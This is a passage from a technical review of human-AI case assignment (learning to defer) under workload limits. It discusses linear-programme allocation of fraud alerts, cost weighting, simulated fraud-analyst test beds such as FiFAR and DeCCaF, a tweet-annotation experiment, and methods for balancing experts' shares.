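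Other rules break the whole-number property. *On Solving the Assignment Problem with Conflicts* (2025) uses CP-SAT to solve assignments in which certain pairs of choices cannot both occur. Suppose three applications come from the same address, and the bank does not want any analyst to review more than one of them. Analyst A has room for all three and would gain 0.20 on each. If the bank writes a separate rule for each pair, the linear programme gives A half of every application, for a gain of 0.30, but A can take only one, for a gain of 0.20. Here the bank could instead write a single rule, "at most one of the three", which fits in a flow network. An arbitrary list of conflicting pairs generally has no such shortcut, and even finding the largest conflict-free set of cases for one analyst is NP-hard.

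### Cases of unequal length

A more common complication is that some cases take longer than others. If the bank measures an analyst's limit in minutes, cases use up different amounts of it. Operations researchers call this version the generalised assignment problem.

Take an analyst with 60 minutes left and three alerts:

| Alert | Minutes | Gain over the classifier | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
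| X | 40 | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| Y | 30 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| Z | 30 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

The linear programme assigns the analyst all of X and two-thirds of Y, for a gain of 0.46, but a real analyst cannot handle two-thirds of an alert. Taking X alone gains 0.32 and leaves 20 minutes unused, while Y and Z together fill the hour and gain 0.39. The best plan using only whole alerts therefore leaves out X, even though X has the highest gain per minute.

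A mixed-integer solver uses branching to find the best plan that assigns only whole alerts. It solves the problem once with Y included and once with Y left out, still allowing fractions of the other alerts, which gives upper bounds of 0.45 and 0.44. It divides each branch again in the same way and drops any branch whose bound is no better than the best whole-alert plan found so far. On hard instances, the number of branches can grow very large.

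For one analyst, a reliable alternative is to go through the alerts one at a time and record the best gain for every possible number of minutes used. With 80 alerts and a 480-minute day, this takes about 38,000 entries. For more analysts, the bank has to track every combination of minutes used. For each alert, that means about 110 million combinations with three analysts and more than 10²⁴ with nine. The general problem is NP-hard, and it stays hard even if every case takes a small whole number of minutes, as long as the number of analysts can grow.

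The difficulty matters less when the batch is large and the cases are short. A corner solution of a linear programme has no more non-zero variables than the programme has rules. Monday's problem has 83 rules, one for each of the 80 alerts and one for each of the three analysts. Every alert needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves three to spare, so the solution can split at most three alerts. The bank can give those three to the classifier and stay within every analyst's hours. The loss is at most what the analysts would have gained on three alerts out of 80. But if each analyst has time for only two or three long investigations a day, one split case per analyst is a large part of the work, and an exact solver is worth the extra computing time.

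All of this assumes that the bank knows how long each alert will take. Limiting the number of cases instead requires no such estimates, but it treats a five-minute alert and an hour-long one as equal.

### When errors have different costs

The sum at the start of this section also gives every correct decision the same value. Alves and colleagues assume that a false alarm, meaning the rejection of an honest applicant, is 0.057 times as bad as a missed fraud, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 false alarms.

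They had no cost figures from a bank, so they derived this ratio from a performance target, which was to catch as much fraud as possible while flagging no more than 5% of honest applications. Their screening model met the target at a cut-off *t* on its estimated probability of fraud. If *t* is the best cut-off, accepting and rejecting an application at *t* must have the same expected cost. If a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs *λ*, then *λ*(1 − *t*) = *t*, so *λ* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The cut-off in their appendix is 0.051, which gives 0.054 rather than 0.057, but the difference is too small to matter here. They caution that a different model would have a different cut-off and imply a different ratio.

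To bring these costs into the system, they reweight the training data. Each past fraud counts as 1 and each honest application as 0.057 when the classifier and the expertise model learn from them. For a single case, this leads to the right choice. Let *p* be an alert's probability of fraud. Let *m*ⱼ be the chance that decider *j* accepts the application if it is fraudulent, and *f*ⱼ the chance that *j* rejects it if it is honest. The expected cost of giving the alert to *j* is

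*p* *m*ⱼ + *λ*(1 − *p*) *f*ⱼ.

A model that learns from reweighted data estimates a different quantity, the chance of an error when frauds count fully and honest applications count *λ*:

*e*ⱼ = [*p* *m*ⱼ + *λ*(1 − *p*) *f*ⱼ] / [*p* + *λ*(1 − *p*)].

The numerator is the expected cost. The denominator, which we call the alert's weight *w*, is the same for every decider. Dividing all of an alert's costs by the same number does not change which is lowest, so the decider with the lowest *e*ⱼ also has the lowest expected cost.

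In a batch, the alerts compete for slots, and their weights differ. An alert with a fraud probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5 + 0.057 × 0.5, or about 0.53. With a fraud probability of 0.02, the weight is about 0.076. An equal reduction in *e*ⱼ is therefore worth seven times as much on the first alert. To minimise the total cost, the bank has to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ (1 − *e*ᵢⱼ) *z*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose an analyst with one free slot misses 2% of frauds and wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants. The classifier would reject the first alert and accept the second, because those automatic decisions have the lower expected loss.

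| Fraud probability | Weight | Classifier's reweighted chance of being right | Analyst's | Analyst's lead | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.529 | 0.946 | 0.970 | 0.024 | 0.0128 |
| 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.736 | 0.847 | 0.111 | 0.0084 |

Without the weights, the bank would send the analyst the second alert, where the lead is more than four times as large. Sending the first alert instead would save about 50% more.

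The objective, as Alves and colleagues print it, omits this weight. It adds up the estimated chances of being right, and neither the main text nor the appendix multiplies them by a cost for each alert. Their assignments are therefore not guaranteed to have the lowest total cost, even if every estimate is correct. If the estimates were correct, adding the weights could not raise the expected cost and might lower it, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell by how much.

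The correction needs no new model. The weight is *λ* / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*s*), where *s* is the fraud probability that the classifier gives after training on reweighted data. The correction also doesn't make the problem harder to solve, because it changes only the sum and not the rules.

In payment fraud, the cost also depends on the amount, since missing a $5,000 fraud is worse than missing a $20 one. For such cases, Alves and colleagues propose studying models that predict the cost of a decision directly. The bank could then minimise the sum of predicted costs without reweighting.

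### A test with people who label tweets

*Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling* (Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba, 2026) tested the linear programme on real human decisions. Four crowdworkers and a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, guessed which of four emojis had followed each of 3,000 tweets. The crowdworkers were right 35%, 33%, 38% and 48% of the time, and the language model 44%. Because all five had labelled the same tweets, the researchers could look up the result of any assignment.

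They trained their system on 2,100 tweets and tested it on 450. Its expertise model has two parts. A classifier estimates how likely each emoji is to be the right one for a given tweet, and a table for each annotator estimates how often that annotator picks an emoji when it is right. Multiplying the two and adding over the four emojis gives the annotator's estimated accuracy on that tweet. The linear programme then assigns the 450 test tweets to five annotators, including the language model, with a limit of 90 each, so every annotator has to take exactly 90.

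| Method | Keeps to the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | 0.39 |
| Linear programme with each annotator's average accuracy | Yes | 0.39 |
| Linear programme with an estimate for each tweet | Yes | 0.42 |
| Best annotator on similar tweets | No | 0.47 |
| Learning to defer | No | 0.48 |

When each person's share of the cases is fixed, assigning by average accuracy does no better than assigning at random, as expected from the proof by Wu and colleagues. Using accuracy estimates for each tweet raises accuracy by three percentage points, or about 13 more correct labels in 450. The gain is small, given standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 in these results.

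Moriyama and colleagues describe their accuracy as comparable to that of the methods without limits. That description is generous, because their accuracy is five or six points lower. But the learning-to-defer system reached an accuracy of 0.48 by sending all 450 tweets to the best crowdworker, five times the limit. With more training data, the methods without limits divided the work even less evenly.

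The limit alone does not explain the gap. For one of the emojis, the best crowdworker was right on only 27% of the tweets, while the language model was right on 65%. Based on the accuracies in the paper's appendix, the system could reach an accuracy of about 0.52 with 90 tweets per annotator if it knew the right emoji in advance and used it only to choose the annotator. This assumes that all four emojis are equally common. Better estimates could therefore make up for the limit in principle, although the text of a tweet may not contain enough information to provide them.

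The researchers also tried giving each annotator a budget instead of a fixed number of tweets. The linear programme then scored 0.45 with estimates for each tweet and 0.44 with averages. Averages are useful here because the shares are no longer fixed, so the system can give more work to accurate, cheap annotators.

Moriyama and colleagues describe assignment with constraints as NP-hard. That is true in general, but not with the limits they use. For example, the best crowdworker costs 0.044 per tweet and has a budget of 3, which is equivalent to a limit of 68 tweets. Their timings are consistent with this easier problem. With ten simulated annotators, the linear programme took about 20 seconds for 10,000 cases and 280 seconds for 100,000. A bank assigning 80 alerts to four deciders has a far smaller problem.

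Each tweet in the experiment went to one annotator, whereas crowdsourcing projects often collect several labels and take the majority. A bank that wanted three analysts to review every alert could change the 1 in the first rule to a 3 and keep the whole-number property. But the chance that the majority is right is not the sum of each analyst's chance of being right, so the bank would need a different objective, and the problem might no longer be a linear programme.

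## Experiments with simulated teams of fraud analysts

Moriyama and colleagues could score any assignment because all five annotators had labelled every tweet. A bank's records usually hold only one analyst's decision per alert, so researchers can't tell from them what another analyst would have decided.

To test a way of assigning cases to a team, researchers need many past decisions from each member, a record of who made each one, and a decision from every member on every test case. When Alves and colleagues built *FiFAR* in 2023, they knew of only two suitable public data sets of real decisions. One contains 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts, and the other 1,471 tweets that 170 crowdworkers checked for hate speech. Each crowdworker labelled about 87 tweets, which is very few for learning how that worker's accuracy varies between tweets.

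Fraud data are especially hard to get because of confidentiality, rights and intellectual property, according to *Improving fraud detection with semi-supervised topic modeling and keyword integration*. More generally, Kesgin (2026) observes in *HCCD-DS v2* that most public benchmarks still score only a model's output and leave out the person who makes the final decision.

Alves and colleagues therefore simulated the analysts, who can each review every application.

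### A million synthetic applications

The applications are synthetic as well. Researchers at Feedzai trained a generative model on anonymised records of real applications for bank accounts, then used it to produce one million new ones. These span eight months, and each is labelled fraudulent or honest. The mix of applications changes over time, as it would at a real bank.

A screening model trained on the first three months of data scores applications for fraud. Alves and colleagues used the fourth month's data to set its cut-off so that it flagged 5% of honest applications. At that cut-off, the model caught 57.9% of frauds in the fourth month but only 52.1% over months four to eight.

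In months four to seven, each alert goes to one simulated analyst at random, which produces the kind of history a bank would have. An assignment system is trained on months four to six, tuned on month seven, and tested on month eight.

### How a simulated analyst makes mistakes

Many earlier simulations used crude experts, like the ones Keswani and colleagues made reliable on one group of cases and clueless on the rest. Alves and colleagues wanted errors that vary gradually with the details of a case. Their program starts from the right answer and flips it with a certain probability:

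- chance of rejecting an honest application = σ(*β*₀ − *αs*)
- chance of accepting a fraudulent one = σ(*β*₁ + *αs*)

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The quantity *s* is a weighted sum of the application's features and the screening model's score, with different weights for each analyst. The two *β* values set the analyst's basic error rates, and *α* sets how strongly the features affect those rates.

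Take an analyst with both *β* values at −1.5:

| *αs* for the application | Chance of rejecting it if honest | Chance of accepting it if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 62% | 3% |
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 3% | 62% |

So *s* measures leniency. In the 2024 version of the test bed, Alves and colleagues gave the screening score a negative weight, which makes analysts stricter when the score is high. They also gave the applicant's age a negative weight, so that every analyst is somewhat unfair to older applicants. Each of the other features had a 30% chance of influencing a given analyst.

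In every row of the table, the formula makes the odds that an analyst rejects a fraud about 20 times the odds that the same analyst rejects an honest application with the same features. An analyst can still do badly on some applications by being much too strict or much too lenient. But no analyst is better at telling one kind of fraud from honest applications than another kind, as a real specialist in stolen identities would be.

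In the 2024 version, Alves and colleagues also set how good the analysts are relative to the classifier. They drew each analyst's average cost from a bell curve centred on the classifier's cost, with a standard deviation of 20% of that cost, and capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. A typical analyst is therefore about as good as the classifier by design, so a bank can't use the experiments to find out whether its own analysts are.

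### Fifty analysts and three ways to divide the work

*FiFAR* has 50 analysts in four groups with similar overall error rates. Standard analysts use about twelve features as well as the screening score. Model-agreeing analysts rely heavily on the score. Sparse analysts use fewer features, and unfair analysts are especially likely to reject honest older applicants.

Alves and colleagues ran 300 scenarios. Each batch held 250 or 5,000 applications, and analysts could review up to a fifth or up to half of it. Either the whole team was available or half was absent. Analysts' capacities were either equal or varied, and the team could come from all four groups or just one. They repeated each combination with different random draws.

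In each batch, the system declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, passed the next highest to analysts until their slots were full, and accepted the rest. The choice of applications for human review therefore did not depend on the analysts' abilities. One method divided those applications among the team at random, another by greedy assignment, and a third by batch optimisation with a linear programme.

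Greedy assignment and batch optimisation used the same expertise model, which estimated the chance of a false alarm and of a missed fraud for each pair of application and analyst. Both methods tried to minimise the predicted loss, which counts 1 for a missed fraud and about 0.054 for a false alarm.

In a typical scenario with a mixed team, batches of 250 cases and a fifth of each batch going to analysts, the model alone lost 918 over the test month. Random assignment lost 753, while greedy assignment and batch optimisation both lost 780. Using analysts clearly reduced losses, but random assignment did better than the two methods that used what the bank had learned about them. It had the lowest average loss in all 16 settings with a mixed team.

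The results changed when the team came from a single group. In the scenarios below, batches have 250 applications, people review up to half of each batch, everyone is present and all capacities are equal. Each figure is an average with its standard deviation:

| Team | Random | Greedy | Batch optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 759 ± 14 | 790 ± 4 | 765 ± 13 |
| Standard | 739 ± 9 | 773 ± 9 | 782 ± 6 |
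| Model-agreeing | 815 ± 11 | 900 ± 4 | 783 ± 5 |
| Sparse | 752 ± 11 | 738 ± 8 | 737 ± 11 |
| Unfair | 722 ± 9 | 708 ± 3 | 687 ± 8 |

With model-agreeing analysts, greedy assignment lost 900, hardly better than having no analysts. Batch optimisation lost 783 with the same estimates. One possible reason is that analysts who follow the same score tend to be good and bad at the same applications. The same few people would then rank first on almost every application, and greedy assignment would use up their slots early.

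For a mixed team, the choice between greedy assignment and batch optimisation made little difference. The average loss over the 16 settings was 780 with greedy assignment and 778 with batch optimisation. Batch optimisation did better in eight settings, worse in five and the same in three. The two settings where it did clearly better, by 22 and 25, both had small batches, a full team and half of each batch assigned to people.

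Increasing the batch size from 250 applications to 5,000 lowered the average loss from batch optimisation by only about 3. When people reviewed up to half of each batch, its loss was 12 to 18 higher with half the team absent than with everyone present. When people reviewed only a fifth, absences had no clear effect.

### Why modelling the analysts backfired

Alves and colleagues suggest that the expertise model had too few frauds to learn from. Most applications are honest, so an analyst's history includes many cases where they could raise a false alarm and few where they could miss a fraud. Both methods that used the model reduced false alarms but also caught fewer frauds. Since one missed fraud costs as much as about 19 false alarms, the reduction in false alarms usually doesn't make up for the additional missed frauds.

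Poor estimates alone would not necessarily do worse than chance, since choosing analysts by pure noise would amount to choosing at random. But in this test bed, lenient analysts raise fewer false alarms and also miss more frauds.

Suppose an application has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and three analysts are available. One is strict on it, one is balanced and one is lenient, with the error rates from the table above. The expected loss per 100 such applications is about 3.3 with the strict analyst, 1.8 with the balanced one and 3.3 with the lenient one, so picking at random loses 2.8 on average. A system that can predict false alarms but not missed frauds always picks the lenient analyst, who raises the fewest false alarms, and so loses 3.3.

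The expertise model worked better on the simpler teams. Alves and colleagues think this is because sparse, unfair and model-agreeing analysts depend on few features or mostly on one, which makes their mistakes easier to predict. Batch optimisation did better than random assignment in all 12 settings with these teams, though by only 3 in one of them.

The expertise model also learned that analysts in the mixed team wrongly reject more older applicants. This improved fairness by narrowing the gap in false-alarm rates between the age groups, even though the total loss rose. Under random assignment, the false-alarm rate in the better-treated group was 29% to 30% of the rate in the worse-treated group. Under batch optimisation, it was 32% to 37%.

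### Nine analysts in six scenarios

In 2024, Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It combines the classifier, the expertise model for the whole team and the batch formulation from the previous section. This time the system could also choose which alerts the classifier decided.

The test used nine simulated analysts and six scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the screening model flagged 5% or 15% of honest applications, and a missed fraud counted as much as 88, 17.5 or 3.5 false alarms. Each scenario had its own team, but the nine analysts' feature weights did not change between scenarios. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, with one decision for each alert.

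Each scenario had 25 variations, which combined five random assignments of the past alerts with five sets of capacities. In one set, each analyst and the classifier took a tenth of the test alerts. In the other four, the shares varied around a tenth. Alves and colleagues fixed the classifier's share too so they could test how well the system modeled every analyst. They set the shares for the test alerts as a whole, so the experiment provides little evidence about daily rosters.

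The main comparison was with the method of Verma and colleagues that models each expert separately, with greedy assignment added to keep it within the experts' capacity limits. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts, with 95% confidence intervals, in two of the scenarios, both with 5% of honest applications flagged. A missed fraud costs 1 in both columns.

| Method | Missed fraud as bad as 88 false alarms | Missed fraud as bad as 17.5 false alarms |
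|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 0.96 | 4.79 |
| Classifier decides every alert | 0.96 | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 4.0 ± 0.2 |
| One model per expert, greedy | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 3.63 ± 0.07 |
| DeCCaF | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 3.40 ± 0.04 |

In the first column, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. In the second, its costs were 15% lower than those of random assignment and 6% lower than those of the competing method. The classifier was a weak baseline in both scenarios. Compared with rejecting every alert, it reduced costs by only 4% in one scenario and not at all in the other.

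Across all six scenarios, the results against the two competitors were:

| Honest applications flagged | False alarms as bad as one missed fraud | DeCCaF's saving against one model per expert | Variations won against one model per expert | Variations won against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 6% | 13 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 6% | 19 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 8% | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
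| 15% | 88 | 15% | 21 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 10% | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 7% | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Alves and colleagues counted 17 wins out of 25 as statistically significant. By that standard, DeCCaF beat its main rival in five of the six scenarios. The 25 variations share one team and one set of test alerts, so they are not independent, as the test assumes, and the true uncertainty is larger. A different team of nine analysts might have given a different result.

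The main reported result is an average cost reduction of 8.4% against "the baselines". The rounded costs for the six scenarios give an average reduction of about 9% against the rival and 13% against random assignment, so the 8.4% most likely refers to the comparison with the rival.

The scenario where DeCCaF failed to beat random assignment has the same weakness as *FiFAR*. When missing a fraud is so costly, the simulated analysts are very strict, and only 0.3% of their decisions are missed frauds, or about nine per analyst in 2,900 decisions. Each missed fraud counts as much as 88 false alarms in training, so the expertise model had very few examples of the errors that mattered most. Given one correct and one wrong decision by the same analyst, it rated the correct one as more likely to be right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

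The estimates were just as poor when the screening model flagged 15% of honest applications, yet DeCCaF's costs were 15% lower than those of random assignment. This saving probably had little to do with matching alerts to individual analysts. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can still gain by choosing the right alerts for the classifier, whose own estimates were reliable.

### Joint modelling or better allocation?

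Alves and colleagues conclude from the comparison that "there are benefits in jointly modeling the human decision-making processes". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the saving could also have come from batch optimisation, which the other method did not use.

To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed to test a joint model with greedy assignment and separate models with batch optimisation. The quality of the estimates gives some evidence. The joint model was slightly better in most scenarios at ranking correct decisions above wrong ones. It was also better calibrated when a missed fraud was as bad as 17.5 false alarms, but the separate models were better calibrated when it was as bad as 3.5. DeCCaF's costs were still 7% to 8% lower in the latter scenarios, which suggests that the allocation step contributed there.

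*FiFAR* gives more direct evidence because it used the same estimates for greedy assignment and batch optimisation. The effect of batch optimisation ranged from a reduction in loss of about 120 with model-agreeing analysts to an increase of 20 in one setting with standard analysts. Neither experiment shows that batch optimisation gives a fixed percentage gain.

Even *FiFAR* tests only part of the step, because it fixed in advance which applications went to people. As the four-case example showed, much of the value of planning a batch can come from deciding which cases should go to a person. DeCCaF made that decision, but its objective left out the weight for each alert. The 2023 programme avoided this problem by adding up predicted losses directly.

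A single expertise model for the whole team lost to random assignment in 2023 but usually beat it in 2024. Several differences between the systems may explain this. The later system modeled nine analysts instead of 50, and it could assign alerts that suited the classifier to the classifier. It also learned only the chance that an analyst is right, instead of the chances of four separate outcomes. Alves and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time. But they found that costs rose for both DeCCaF and its rival when they had less training data, so the amount of history per analyst is plausibly part of the explanation.

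A team of fifty analysts can review more alerts than a team of nine, but the same history then contains fewer cases per analyst. A bank with little history per analyst should compare any learned assignment with random assignment before using it.

### How the simulated analysts compare with real ones

In 2025 the journal *Scientific Data* published OpenL2D, a general tool for creating simulated experts, together with *FiFAR*. Feedzai (2025) announced that researchers could change the experts' properties and build similar data sets for other fields. A generative model produced the applications underlying the 30,000 cases in *FiFAR*, although Feedzai calls the cases "real-world".

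Feedzai reports as its main finding that the performance of deferral methods varies widely with the diversity and capacity of the available experts. The 2023 *FiFAR* results already showed this variation. Random assignment was the best of the three methods for the mixed and standard teams, and batch optimisation was the best for the other three teams. A ranking of methods from one simulated team is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank for another, and even weaker evidence of how they would rank for a team of real people.

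Feedzai says the simulated decision-making draws on behavioural science. In the 2023 paper, Alves and colleagues list general traits they wanted to reproduce, such as uneven skill, inconsistency and a tendency to follow a model's score. Their evidence that experts are inconsistent comes from judges and people who estimate how long software projects will take. In the 2024 test bed, the analysts' weights are drawn at random rather than based on any real fraud analyst's record.

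The simulation leaves out several things that would affect a real team. Each feature can push an analyst's error rate in only one direction, which Alves and colleagues warn may exaggerate biases. The simulated analysts don't improve with practice or become less accurate as the day goes on. The training data also include the right answer for every alert. A real bank seldom finds out whether an applicant it turned away was honest, so its expertise model would have a less reliable record of false alarms.

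Alves and colleagues say that simulated experts cannot replace real ones, and they advise researchers to use real decisions wherever these exist. A bank would have to train the system on its own analysts' decisions.

Synthetic data can still be useful if results on them hold for real data. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* tests this for SynthAML, a collection of synthetic money-laundering alerts, and finds that performance on it carries over to real data. But the test covered models that predict which alerts a bank will report, so it doesn't show that simulated analysts make the same mistakes as real ones.

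A bank that assigns alerts at random could run a similar check for a team without any extra reviews. Suppose it divided 9,000 past alerts at random among nine analysts. For about 1,000 of them, a new method would have chosen the same analyst. The bank could use the results on those 1,000 alerts to estimate how well the method would have done, and could compare several methods this way. It would still lack the correct answers for the applicants it turned away.

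Newer simulators extend the approach to other kinds of fraud. *PixSim* (2026) simulates instant-payment fraud, efforts to stop or recover the money, and a team of analysts with limited capacity. Delays matter more for instant payments than for account applications, because an alert can lose its value while it waits.

### Applications unlike those in the training data

Fraudsters change tactics, and an expertise model can make wrong predictions with high confidence on applications unlike any in its training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) tested two remedies on the same million synthetic applications.

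The first remedy estimates how familiar an application is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a familiar application, the system uses its estimate of the analyst's accuracy on that case. For an unfamiliar one, it moves towards the analyst's average accuracy in the past. With *d* for familiarity, the adjusted estimate is

σ(*d* × logit(estimate for this case) + (1 − *d*) × logit(past average)),

where logit is the inverse of σ. Suppose the expertise model gives an analyst a 0.95 chance of being right on an unusual application, and the analyst's average is 0.80. If *d* is 0.25, the adjusted estimate is about 0.86.

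The second remedy identifies unfamiliar applications by comparing each application with past frauds and, separately, with past honest applications. If an application resembles neither, the classifier is not allowed to decide it, and it goes to the analyst with the best past average who still has capacity. The usual deferral method handles all other applications.

Pearson found that both remedies beat an existing deferral method, random deferral, and a simpler system that defers cases when the model is unsure. Their advantage was greatest when the data had changed. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) also report in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that both outperformed the leading alternatives in fraud detection and gave better-calibrated estimates.

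The result fits what happened with *FiFAR*, where bad estimates did more harm than no estimates. With fixed shares, assigning by averages does no better than assigning at random, so the first remedy in effect moves closer to random assignment among the analysts as applications become less familiar. The second remedy gives unfamiliar applications to the analysts with the best averages, so a sudden increase in such applications could use up those analysts' slots and leave fewer for familiar cases where their skill is known to help.

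## Four ways to limit an expert's workload

In their fraud simulations, Alves and colleagues set the number of cases each analyst could take, then assigned cases within those limits. Other researchers build workload limits into the system's training, and they often limit something other than the number of cases per person. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which proposes a deferral method that needs no training, briefly reviews earlier work on "workload control". One method it lists sets a share of cases for each expert, while another limits only the proportion of all cases that go to people.

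A bank whose analysts can each review 20 alerts a day needs to know which kind of workload limit a method enforces. Let *π*ⱼ(*x*) be the probability that the system sends a case with features *x* to expert *j*, and let *p*ⱼ(*x*) be the probability that the expert decides it correctly. The classifier decides it correctly with probability *p*₀(*x*). Let *z*ᵢⱼ be 1 if expert *j* gets case *i* and 0 otherwise.

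| Kind of control | Formula | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit for each expert and period | Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*(*b*, *j*) in every batch *b* | Expert *j* never gets more than *H*(*b*, *j*) cases in a batch |
| Long-run share for each expert | average of *π*ⱼ(*x*) = *α*ⱼ | Expert *j* gets a fraction *α*ⱼ of all cases over time |
| Budget for all deferrals together | average of the sum of *π*ⱼ(*x*) over all human experts ≤ *B* | People decide at most a fraction *B* of all cases over time |
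| Fixed charge per deferral | send *x* to *j* only if *p*ⱼ(*x*) − *β*ⱼ ≥ *p*₀(*x*) | Expert *j* beats the classifier by at least *β*ⱼ on every case received |

Only the capacity limit holds every day. Wu and colleagues require their shares to hold in expectation over time, so an expert can still get too many cases on some days. Suppose 200 alerts arrive each day and each one has an independent 10% chance of going to a particular analyst. The analyst gets 20 a day on average, but more than 20 on about 44% of days.

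A single budget for all deferrals limits only the team's total, so one person can still get all the work. Wu and colleagues point out that a budget in money could similarly let a cheap agent that performs well take every case, and that setting each agent's share of the cases prevents this.

### Why a fixed charge is not a cap

Several deferral methods include a constant penalty for using each expert. For example, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a term *β*ⱼ to the penalty for deferring to expert *j*. Raising *β*ⱼ sends that expert fewer cases, so it can look like a way to enforce a limit.

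Suppose an expert has 20 slots a day, and the bank has chosen a charge that sends this expert 10% of alerts:

| Alerts that day | Sent to the expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Ten slots stand idle |
| 200 | 20 | The slots are exactly filled |
| 300 | 30 | Ten cases are over the limit |

The charge determines what percentage of alerts go to the expert, but the expert can only review a fixed number per day. To fill exactly 20 slots every day, the bank would have to adjust the charge to the number of alerts. If the expert's lead over the classifier is spread evenly from 0 to 0.40, a charge of 0.36 sends 10% of alerts to the expert. Filling 20 slots would require a charge of 0.32 on the day with 100 alerts and about 0.373 on the day with 300.

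Even on the quiet day, keeping the charge at 0.36 loses the bank about 3.4 correct decisions, because the ten idle slots could have gone to alerts on which the expert's lead averages 0.34. On the busy day, the charge gives the bank no way to choose which ten cases to drop.

A shadow price enters the rule in the same way as a fixed charge, but the bank calculates it from the limits and the cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly describes the cost of a deferral as dependent on the current state of the system when experts have limited capacity.

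### Training a system to divide the work

In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) control each expert's share of the cases during training. They have radiologists in mind. Radiologists earn a fixed salary, so a system that favours the most accurate one gives that person more work for the same pay. They argue that setting the cost of using each expert in proportion to salary would not help, because radiologists earn similar amounts.

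Their system has a classifier and a gating model, which is a neural network that takes a case and gives each decider a probability of getting it. Past records do not show who should have decided each case. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the right decider as a hidden quantity and use expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two steps:

1. For each training case *i*, multiply the gating model's probability for each decider *j* by the probability that *j* gives to the correct answer. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and call them *q*ᵢⱼ.
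2. Train the gating model to predict these numbers from the features of the case, and train the classifier on the correct answers.

Most experts have labelled only some of the training cases, so the system also uses a separate network for each expert to estimate the missing labels.

Without a limit, this procedure tends to send most of the work to the strongest deciders. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a correction between the two steps. They set a lower and an upper bound on each decider's average share, then look for new numbers that respect the bounds and stay as close as possible to the old ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The solution is

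new *q*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢⱼ *e*^(−*λ*ⱼ) / Σₖ *q*ᵢₖ *e*^(−*λ*ₖ).

Each decider has a single *λ*ⱼ for all cases. It is positive if the decider would otherwise exceed the upper bound, negative if the decider would otherwise fall below the lower bound, and zero if neither bound matters. The correction subtracts *λ*ⱼ from the logarithm of each of the decider's scores, as a shadow price would. A gradient method finds the *λ*ⱼ values by solving a small minimisation problem with one or two unknowns per decider.

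Suppose A and B are the only deciders, and A may take at most half of three cases:

| Case | A's number before | A's number after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The correction divides A's odds by four on every case, which corresponds to a *λ* of about 1.39. A is still the top choice for case 1. The gating model now learns from the corrected numbers.

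Training applies the correction to one small batch of cases at a time. A small batch may contain mostly cases that suit one expert, and the correction then forces some of them onto others. Nguyen and colleagues tried batches of 20, 50 and 100 with two pathologists and 30% of the labels missing. Average accuracy over all levels of coverage (the share of cases that the classifier decides alone) was 87.6% with batches of 20, 90.1% with 50 and 90.5% with 100.

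### What equal shares cost

The most informative test used images of colon tissue from Chaoyang hospital in China. Three pathologists had sorted each image into one of four categories, and the majority vote counted as the correct answer. By that standard, the pathologists were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time, and the classifier 82%. Nguyen and colleagues removed half of each pathologist's labels from the training data. They compared two systems, one that didn't control how work was divided among the pathologists and one that aimed for equal shares.

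With two pathologists, the target for the classifier was 50% of the images. With three, it was 25%.

| System | Pathologist 1 | Pathologist 2 | Pathologist 3 | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pathologists, no balancing | 31.31% | 14.87% | | 53.82% | 90.13% |
| Two pathologists, equal shares | 24.89% | 20.37% | | 54.74% | 89.69% |
| Three pathologists, no balancing | 16.53% | 12.06% | 46.27% | 25.13% | 97.42% |
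| Three pathologists, equal shares | 26.45% | 23.09% | 26.40% | 24.06% | 96.35% |

Equal shares lowered accuracy by 0.44 percentage points with two pathologists and 1.07 with three, or about 9 and 23 of the 2,139 test images. Nguyen and colleagues put the loss at less than 1%, which is slightly too low for the team of three. The loss is still small given that equal shares nearly halved the busiest pathologist's workload. With the same shares but random assignment, the system would have been right only about 90% of the time, so equal shares kept most of the benefit of matching images to people.

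The test images also show that the method does not enforce a cap. All four deciders in the last row should have received 25%, but Pathologist 1 got 26.45%, about 31 images too many. In the team of two, Pathologist 2 got 20.37% instead of 25%. The correction applies only during training, so the gating model assigns new cases without counting how many each person already has.

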